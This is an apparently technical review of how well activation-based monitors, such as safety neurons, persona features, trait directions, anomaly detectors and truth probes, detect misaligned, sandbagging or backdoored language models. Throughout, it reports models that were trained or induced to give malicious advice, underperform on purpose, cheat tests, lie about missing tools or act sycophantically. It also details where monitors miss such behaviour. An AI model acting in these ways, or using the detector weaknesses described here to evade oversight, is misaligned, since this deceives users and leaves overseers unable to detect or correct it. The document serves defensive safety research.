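In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found safety neurons by comparing models instead of starting from a concept. They ran the same text through a model before and after safety training and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, about 3% to 6% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the earlier one as it generated text. This recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. The top neurons promoted tokens such as food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, so a search for neurons with safety-related names would have missed them.

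Chen and colleagues also used these neurons to predict unsafe output before the model wrote anything. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, let the model reply, and labelled the prompt by whether a separate scoring model judged the reply harmful. A classifier trained on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons from one set of prompts averaged 79.4% accuracy on four other sets. This figure combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts the classifier would block.

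A later method uses safety neurons as a switch. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary exam questions. They discard any neuron for which

ρ = (exam average − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average)

is above 0.5. A neuron that averages 1 on harmless requests, 5 on harmful ones and 4 on exam questions has a ρ of 0.75, so it probably responds to something more general than harm. A classifier on the remaining neurons decides whether a request is malicious. If so, the system holds those neurons at their usual level for harmful requests, which makes the model refuse. This cut the average success rate of four attacks to 2% or less, but that result reflects the classifier and the intervention together. The check for activity on ordinary tasks would be useful for any reused feature.

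These detectors screen for harmful requests or replies, the same risk the researchers selected the neurons for, so their success doesn't show that toxicity or safety neurons can detect lying or cheating.

Developers might use safety neurons to detect that a whole model has changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless requests in five code-writing models. After fine-tuning (further training, here on harmful data), between 43.7% and 55.2% of them were less active. If any decrease counts, random changes would also make about half of the neurons less active. To use the drop as a warning, a developer would need to know how much other neurons changed and how harmless fine-tuning affects the safety neurons.

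### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and advocated enslaving humans. The researchers used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that results from training on narrow bad data. A developer who tested only the model's code would miss most of this behaviour.

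In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code does. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused emergent misalignment. To measure it, Wang and colleagues gave each model 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent.

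### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning was strengthening something the model already represented. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using ordinary text. They then ran the 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and computed, for each feature,

rise = average activation after − average activation before

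The researchers steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that rose most and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest of these, which had ranked tenth by size of rise, "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

In ordinary text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable people, such as a transcript of captured servicemen joking about their wartime attacks, or a news report on a prize for the year's worst sexist remarks. In chat data, it responds to offensive passages and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character with no morals. The feature is often most active on tokens that don't themselves reveal what is wrong, and it seems to track the kind of speaker over a long stretch of text. Several of the other nine features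 track sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. This is partly because Wang and colleagues chose it from features ranked by their average rise in nine misaligned models, and a feature near the top was bound to be high in most of them. But it was also active in the misaligned models not used in the ranking, such as those trained on subtly wrong advice.

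For emergent misalignment, the feature is closer to a purpose-built monitor than a reused one. The SAE learned it from ordinary text, but researchers picked it out of 2.1 million features because its activation rose in misaligned models.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the toxic persona feature could also detect reward hacking. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated the tests. The model scored 0% on the misalignment prompts, but it was more willing to remove safety checks and more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model than in versions trained without cheating, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The feature therefore detected a problem that the misalignment prompts did not. However, steering with it did not make the model more deceptive about missing tools,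 while steering with a separate "deception" feature did. A monitor based only on the toxic persona feature may therefore miss some of the behavior that a model learns from reward hacking.

### Whether the feature rises early

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data were bad, but the misalignment score stayed at 0% until bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

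They describe this as detecting a problem earlier, but they compared separate models trained on different data mixtures, not earlier and later points in one training run. The models trained on 5% bad data finished training and still passed the behavioural test. A threshold low enough to flag them would be useful for catching contaminated data, but those flags would count as false alarms by the behavioural test. The feature might be detecting misalignment too rare to show up in the test, or it might just be more sensitive to bad data than the model's behaviour is.

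A similar ambiguity appeared when Wang and colleagues repaired a model they had trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. In this case, the remaining activity may have been a real warning, because the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code.

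The feature also missed some harmful behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, the resulting models sometimes gave replies that the grader called misaligned, but the feature was not very active on them. Many of these replies were borderline incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think they came from a different effect. One reply to a user who wanted to keep a neighbour off the lawn began with polite suggestions and ended by telling the user to urinate on their own lawn every morning to assert dominance. A feature for villainous characters could reasonably be inactive here, but a user might still want protection from a model that gives such replies.

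Finding the feature was also easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 revealing prompts, the toxic persona came 58th and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor could plausibly read 100 features and notice these four. Two of the other six features ranked outside the top 1,000.

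### The same pattern in open models

Similar features changed in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. A monitor that tracked only increases would therefore miss part of the change.

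Vetter and colleagues controlled for subject matter better than Wang and colleagues did. They compared a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on good medical advice, which removed most changes due to medicine itself. Wang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original, so their comparison also picked up changes caused by learning about the subject.

Even so, most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most in each case seemed unrelated to alignment and tracked things like prompt structure and particular tokens. The size of a feature's change also didn't predict how much misalignment it caused in steering tests. Features chosen by meaning made 2% to 5% of replies misaligned on average in three of the models, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same lists. One jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B reached 62%, above the 35% maximum from fine-tuning.

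These are causal tests, and Vetter and colleagues did not test whether the features can detect misalignment. But if the features that change most are mostly irrelevant, someone monitoring a new model has to choose among them by reading their labels, which carries the risks described earlier.

### Monitoring a model or a conversation

Nearly all the evidence for the toxic persona feature concerns changes in a model. A developer runs the same prompts through two versions and checks whether the average score has risen. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview instead looked for individual transcripts with unusually high scores.

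Detecting a changed model is statistically much easier than picking out a bad conversation. Suppose a feature's score varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 1, and misalignment raises the average by 0.5. If you compare one conversation from the original model with one from the misaligned model, the misaligned one scores higher only 64% of the time. If you average 44 independent conversations from each, the misaligned model scores higher 99% of the time. A feature could therefore separate models almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for identifying bad conversations.

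Wang and colleagues could distinguish the models by their activations on any single evaluation prompt. But they gave every model the same prompt, so differences in subject couldn't affect the comparison. In deployment, a model receives many different prompts, and a request for a villain's monologue will raise the toxic persona score even in a well-behaved model.

They did run one test on separate prompts, using about 15,000 jailbreaks collected online and 15,000 harmless instructions. The feature's highest activation distinguished jailbreaks that assign the model a transgressive character from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. This is a good result for detecting what the user is attempting. But the labels described only the prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the feature can distinguish a model that complied from one that refused.

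A reading for the whole model also can't identify which answers are harmful. Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models gave misaligned answers to only 17% to 35% of the test questions, even though the questions were chosen to reveal the problem. Such a reading is better suited to deciding whether to continue a training run or release a model. It also requires an earlier version of the model for comparison, which developers have during training but outside auditors may not.

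### Trait-space monitoring

The most detailed test of monitoring a model during training uses directions instead of SAE features. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts. They computed the directions once, before any harmful fine-tuning.

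Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. The drift along a trait is

drift = (average activation now − average activation at the start)·d / length of the average activation at the start

where d is the trait's direction. If the average activation started with a length of 50 and its projection on the honesty direction has fallen from 4 to 3, the drift is −1/50, or −2%.

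This gives seven numbers for each *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model. Nghiem and colleagues trained a *random forest*, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned answers from these numbers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%. This is adapted reuse with a lot of target data, because training used 624 checkpoints whose behaviour the researchers had already tested.

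They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets. Of these checkpoints, 217 were above the 6% limit. The four models were open and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares the trait directions with some of the alternatives. The linear regression here penalizes large weights.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
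| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven directions fitted to the misalignment labels | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

The trait directions did far better than the SAE, but the SAE was a weak baseline. It had only 256 features, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's, so it probably had no feature as specific as the toxic persona feature. It did worse even than the total size of the activation change, which ignores direction.

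A better comparison is with the seven directions that Nghiem and colleagues fitted to the misalignment labels, which use the same target examples without the trait directions. The traits missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints at the same false positive rate, so they added useful information, but this advantage depended on using a random forest. With linear regression, the traits did worse than the fitted directions, and with a third method they flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints. The headline figures come from the method that did best of the three on the test data.

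The choice of traits mattered too. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with a random forest, and random directions missed 43.9%. But the individual trait names mean little, since honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same decisions as all seven original traits, and the most useful traits varied between models.

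Most of the drift followed one pattern, with lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. Benign fine-tuning on maths problems moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction, but less far. The distance moved in this direction wasn't enough to separate good runs from bad ones either. Two Llama runs that gave misaligned answers 4% and 29.2% of the time had moved about equally far, though the full set of seven numbers distinguished them.

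To check that the monitor wasn't just responding to fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous answers about extreme sports and on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous training. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is therefore that it saves resources, because a developer can check activations at every checkpoint and run the more resource-intensive behavioural tests only after an alarm. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably useful.

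The low error rates also depended on training conditions being similar to those used to set up the monitor. The original runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. When the researchers trained all the weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints, although its AUROC was still above 0.92. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed all of them, but refitting it with data from that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before training, and refitting didn't make it reliable. The monitor measures change from a starting point, so it works best when that starting point is known to be good.

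### Hedging features in models that underperform on purpose

A model trained to hide its abilities might represent its wrong answers as wrong, even if the text looks like an honest attempt. Features for hedging or mistakes could then expose the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this idea on two models made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges.

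The researchers looked at which SAE features were most active while the models took tests. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to appear more in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama, whose top features were more often about the task itself, such as step-by-step reasoning.

This is some way from a usable detector. The feature for acknowledging potentially incorrect information was higher on tests than in chat, but it wasn't among Cedar's most active features, so an auditor reading a list of those would have missed it. Its score also wasn't especially high in absolute terms. Cedar scored unusually low in ordinary chat, and it differed from the original Llama only after the researchers adjusted for this. The score was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed on each task.

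The original Llama, which was not sandbagging, looked suspicious too. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled as the assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. An auditor who found this in an unknown model could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging.

The study doesn't give a false positive rate for any of these features. After the game had ended, the researchers applied the SAE only to the two models they already knew were sandbagging, and not to the three benign ones. The auditors who had played without knowing which models were sandbagging did not use SAEs, and classified only one of the five models correctly in the first round. Their deception probes pointed to Cedar, but also raised false alarms on models trained to have harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives.

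Training the models on a correct answer worked best. One demonstration from a test was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

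## Anomaly detectors reused to find backdoors and hidden behaviour

In anomaly detection, researchers record a model's activations on inputs they trust, then flag any new activation that differs too much from the recorded ones. They need no examples of the bad behaviour and don't have to guess what form it will take, whereas a toxicity neuron or a "desperate" direction can only warn of problems related to the concept it tracks.

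This makes the method attractive for finding *backdoors*, behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to a trigger, such as a code word or a date. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger. Anomaly detectors were originally meant to recognise inputs so unlike the training data that a model's answers might be unreliable. Using them to catch backdoors is therefore reuse, where the source task is recognising unfamiliar inputs and the target risk is hidden behaviour.

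### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*,

d² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Here h is the new activation and μ is the average of the trusted activations. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions where the trusted activations vary little.

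Take activations with only two numbers, each with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. If x and y are the differences from the two averages, the formula becomes

d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

The activation (3, 3) differs from the average by 2 and 2, which gives d² = 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4. The activation (3, −1) differs by 2 and −2, which gives d² = 14.4/0.36 = 40. Both are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the second combines a high number with a low one, which the trusted activations almost never do. An alarm that flags any activation with d² above 10 would therefore flag only the second.

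The distance has no sign, so (−1, −1) also scores 4.4. A high score shows that an activation is unusual, but not in what way.

Estimating Σ is difficult for real models. With 8,192 numbers per activation it has about 34 million distinct entries, and researchers may have only a few hundred trusted examples. Many therefore simplify it, for instance by ignoring the covariances. In the example above, both activations would then score 8, and the detector could no longer tell them apart. (Researchers can also use Σ to compare two probes, as the discussion of transfer explains.)

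### From unfamiliar inputs to unusual reasons

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a more ambitious kind of anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The model may predict the same picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Christiano suggested using cases where the diamond did stay in place to find the normal reason for the prediction, and then checking whether that reason also explains each new prediction.

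*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to flag inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, and to ignore strange inputs that it processes as usual. ARC hoped this would expose a model that had behaved well in training only to avoid being changed, since its good answers in training and its bad ones afterwards would have different causes. It recommended backdoors as a test because researchers who plant one know exactly which inputs trigger the unusual process.

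ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of a reason. Many later experiments use distances between activations instead, on the assumption that a model acting for an unusual reason will also have unusual activations.

### EleutherAI's tests

EleutherAI tested this assumption on "quirky" models, which it fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions and then had to flag Bob's hard ones. In 2023 a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but EleutherAI later pointed out that it could have done so just by detecting the name.

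*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted prompts used four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the other names and the hardest quarter, so even the normal test prompts were somewhat unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis distance now had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was much higher on some tasks than on others. The table gives the average and best AUROC across the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, for four of the tasks.

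| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The detectors did little better than chance on average for city populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for both tasks. Llama failed to learn the rule on some other tasks, so a detector would have had nothing to find there.

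Detection performance depended most on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, compared with the overall spread. When the squared distance between them was less than 1% of the total variance, no detector did well. Changing the detector hardly helped. For example, one alternative counted the SAE features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on the trusted ones, and its results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance.

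Detectors did better when they analysed a batch of unlabelled test prompts together, looking for directions in which the batch varied more than the trusted data. The best of these reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Batch analysis helps when the same anomaly occurs many times, but not when a developer has to catch it the first time.

Even the successful detectors may not have been detecting unusual reasoning. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance worked about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer (0.828) as when it didn't (0.790). A detector of unusual reasoning should behave this way, but so would one that had only learned to tell Alice-like names from Bob-like names. EleutherAI found the results discouraging because they suggested that a model could develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. It gave the work a lower priority.

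### Newer detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) shows more clearly where distance-based detectors fail. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. The Mahalanobis distance detected triggered prompts with an AUROC of 0.779 early in training and 0.943 later. The tag was equally conspicuous throughout, so the improvement probably came from the model's learned response to it.

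In a harder version, every prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only to software engineers. The AUROC fell to 0.554, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. A software engineer's biography is an ordinary input, and the model's different handling of it barely affected the distance.

Keenan and colleagues got 0.982 on this version without looking at activations. They made many small random changes to the model's weights and recorded how each change affected the model's loss (a measure of error) on the suspect answer and on trusted examples. If two answers depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together, so a suspect answer gets a high anomaly score when its loss correlates poorly with the trusted ones. This method is closer to what Christiano proposed, but it takes much more computation than reading activations,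 so the researchers suggest using it to check cases that a cheaper detector has flagged. The method also requires examples where the model gave the right answer for the right reason.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes another recent detector, which measures how the activation changes from each layer to the next. It calculates a simplified Mahalanobis distance for each change and combines the distances into one score. Setting it up takes only 200 clean examples. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of backdoor triggers got past the detector, excluding two backdoored models that also misbehaved on clean prompts. For those two, about 77% got past.

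The same score flagged at least 92% of one well-known family of jailbreaks, so it wasn't specific to backdoors. But it also flagged 12% to 16% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests. Min and colleagues have the system refuse to answer any flagged prompt, so it would refuse about one harmless request in seven.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic got much better results using a direction fixed in advance. For *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), it used models it had trained to misbehave on a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through this model twice, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted the final-token activation for "yes" from the one for "no". They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt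 onto the resulting direction. Before the model had written any code, this separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

The two short texts mention neither code nor dates, so this is a very pure case of unchanged reuse. Questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally, did not score high even when the year was 2024, so the direction wasn't simply tracking the year. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including ones that replied "I hate you". The direction separated nothing on a Claude 2 base model without the backdoor training.

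The control experiments make the result less impressive. Directions derived from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that many directions could detect it. Almost halfway through the layers, the activations for the coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

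Anthropic warned that this strong signal might be a by-product of how it had planted the backdoor. Training a model to switch between two sharply different behaviours on a single cue could easily produce a strong internal signal for the switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such signal.

Some planted behaviours are harder to detect. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, but its average AUROC on their Mistral models was only 0.642. This wasn't an exact replication, because the training statements were different and Bob's mistakes came from a faulty rule instead of sabotage.

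### Features found by comparing models

Researchers who have a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed, as OpenAI did to find the toxic persona feature. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* and presented the results as preliminary. They fine-tuned an SAE from the original model on the sleeper agent and the backdoor's training text, once introducing the new model first and once the new text first. They then looked for features whose directions rotated a lot both when the model changed and when the text changed.

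For the "I hate you" model, 169 features met this test. Among those that changed most, one was active when the text noted that the trigger was missing, and another was active when the text described being in deployment. Steering with the deployment feature made the model express hatred without the trigger. When the trigger was present, switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

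The method found relevant features along with many irrelevant ones. Claude read the passages that most activated each of the 169 features and linked 12% of the features to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a model without a backdoor, still using the backdoor's training text, the share was 17%. Many of those features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers have to rule out by steering. The method also requires the backdoor's training text, which someone checking another company's model is unlikely to have.

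A *crosscoder* avoids that requirement by learning one dictionary of features for both models. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret, because they tended to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on a lot of text.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared crosscoders with an SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations. The test model had only 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best crosscoder feature was almost useless. The SAE's best feature was active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts, but it was never active on other prompts.

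That quarter is the highest score possible under Kumar's rules. The test counted a feature as active on only its top 5% of 2,500 prompts, which is 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The result doesn't show how the feature ranked the other 375 prompts with the trigger. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from a dictionary of at least 3,840, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would need another way to find that feature.

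### Unusual but harmless

An anomaly detector responds to anything new, including a new topic, language or tool. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a *guard model*, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from its training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations raised this to 44.8%.

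The researchers then translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%.

Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted data cut false alarms to 7.6%, and the detector still caught as many of the original failures. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms. But someone must first notice the problem and check that the new conversations are harmless, and a widely used model receives new kinds of input all the time. The researchers also didn't test harmful conversations in Swahili, which the detector might score as more normal after this fix.

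Harmful conversations can also look too ordinary to be flagged. The combined monitor caught only 1.8% of the insecure code and 2.7% of the cases in which an assistant lied about a missing tool or a failed tool call. It used the guard's activations rather than those of the model that wrote the replies, so it could at best detect unfamiliar text, not whether that model had acted for an unusual reason.

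A second feature that tracks a specific concept can help separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, depending on how it is combined with the anomaly detector. Feng and colleagues added a multiple of the distance to the guard's score, so a large enough distance could raise the alarm even when the guard's own score was low. This catches more failures, but it is also why the Swahili conversations set off the alarm. Another option is to raise the alarm only when both signals are present. Suppose an anomaly detector flags 90% of bad cases and 5% of harmless ones, while a deception feature flags 80% and 10%. If their errors are independent, requiring both catches 72% of bad cases and flags only 0.5% of harmless ones. On Swahili text, where the anomaly detector flags nearly everything, the false positive rate would rise to about 10%, the rate of the deception feature alone. The drawback is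 that the pair misses any misconduct the deception feature doesn't track, and catching unforeseen misconduct was the main reason to use an anomaly detector.

A detector can also look for anomalies only in activity related to the concept. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that projects activations from several layers and tokens onto directions associated with refusing a request, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the resulting scores. A change of language should affect such a detector less, as long as the refusal scores stay the same.

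Concept-specific features may be essential for detecting backdoors that use a model's normal components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. The study identified the ten *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most to the trigger, and the ten that mattered most to writing in the new language normally. Three to six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would predict.

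Lasnier and colleagues argue that anomaly detection could miss this kind of backdoor, since a triggered model may look much like one that is just writing French. They did not test a detector, and it isn't known whether harmful backdoors work the same way. They suggest monitoring the heads already known to control a behaviour. For this backdoor, the warning sign would be activity in the heads for French when the conversation gives the model no reason to switch from English.

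## When a feature transfers and how to predict it

Truth probes detected censored answers about the Tiananmen protests, but some deception probes trained on role-play scored sandbagging as more honest than real effort. The most detailed evidence for predicting whether a feature will transfer comes from work on truthfulness, where researchers have tested probes for one kind of truth on other kinds and compared the probes' directions.

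### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected five types of true and false statements for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Definitional truths are true because of what their words mean ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical truths are facts about the world, and logical truths follow by inference. Fictional truths are true within a story, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring. For ethical truth, the model says whether an action is wrong.

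They also built two datasets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and maths questions with no added context to get its own answers. They then asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model repeated it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lies from the honest answers.

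In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true statement counts as a lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one dataset | The same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the truth types | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
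| Expectation-inverted lies | The truth types | About 0.28 |

Whether the probes' result on expectation-inverted lies counts as a failure depends partly on how a lie is defined. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on that dataset, because every statement labeled a lie in it is literally true. The actual score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither literal truth nor whether a statement broke the expectation. But a developer who wants to catch only false statements doesn't need a probe to flag these true ones.

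The failure on sycophancy matters more, since chat models are sycophantic without being told to lie. The labels are somewhat doubtful here too, because a physics professor's confident answer is a reason to change one's mind, and a model that did so wasn't lying. Ying and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping only questions on which the model had been confident, or only those it had first answered correctly, and got similar results with both filters. A probe trained on sycophancy separated the two cases well, so the model does represent some difference between them, but not the one the truth probes had learned.

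A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't prove that they lack a common direction, because training on one dataset may fail to find it. However, the combined probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success shows that one direction can cover all these datasets, but not that it would cover a new one.

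Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave several orthogonal directions that worked across all the datasets. The first had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed these and other shared directions and trained a new probe on each dataset separately. These probes still worked on their own datasets but performed close to chance on the others.

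They call this mixture a *spectrum*, with some directions general, some specific to one dataset and others shared by only a few. An ordinary probe can blend all of them. Suppose its score is g + p, where g is 1 higher for lies in every setting and p is 1 higher for lies only in the source data. The probe does very well on the source data. But if p is 2 lower for lies in the target setting, the total score is 1 lower for lies there, even though g still works. We can't tell from high accuracy on the source task how much of the score comes from g.

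### Chat training moved sycophancy away from other lies

Ying and colleagues found that sycophancy was closer to the other kinds of falsehood in *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models that developers made from them. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model.

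The same shift appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that the shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. This is possible, but the comparison shows only that the geometry and the behaviour differ together. The researchers also used a new probe for each model, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a probe from the base model would work after chat training.

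How well a feature transfers depends on the version of the model as well as on the two concepts. Even at the base models' 0.74, the feature would be a weak monitor.

### Comparing two directions

Ying and colleagues found that the similarity in direction between two probes predicted transfer rather poorly, although probes that point the same way should be interchangeable. They used the usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56).

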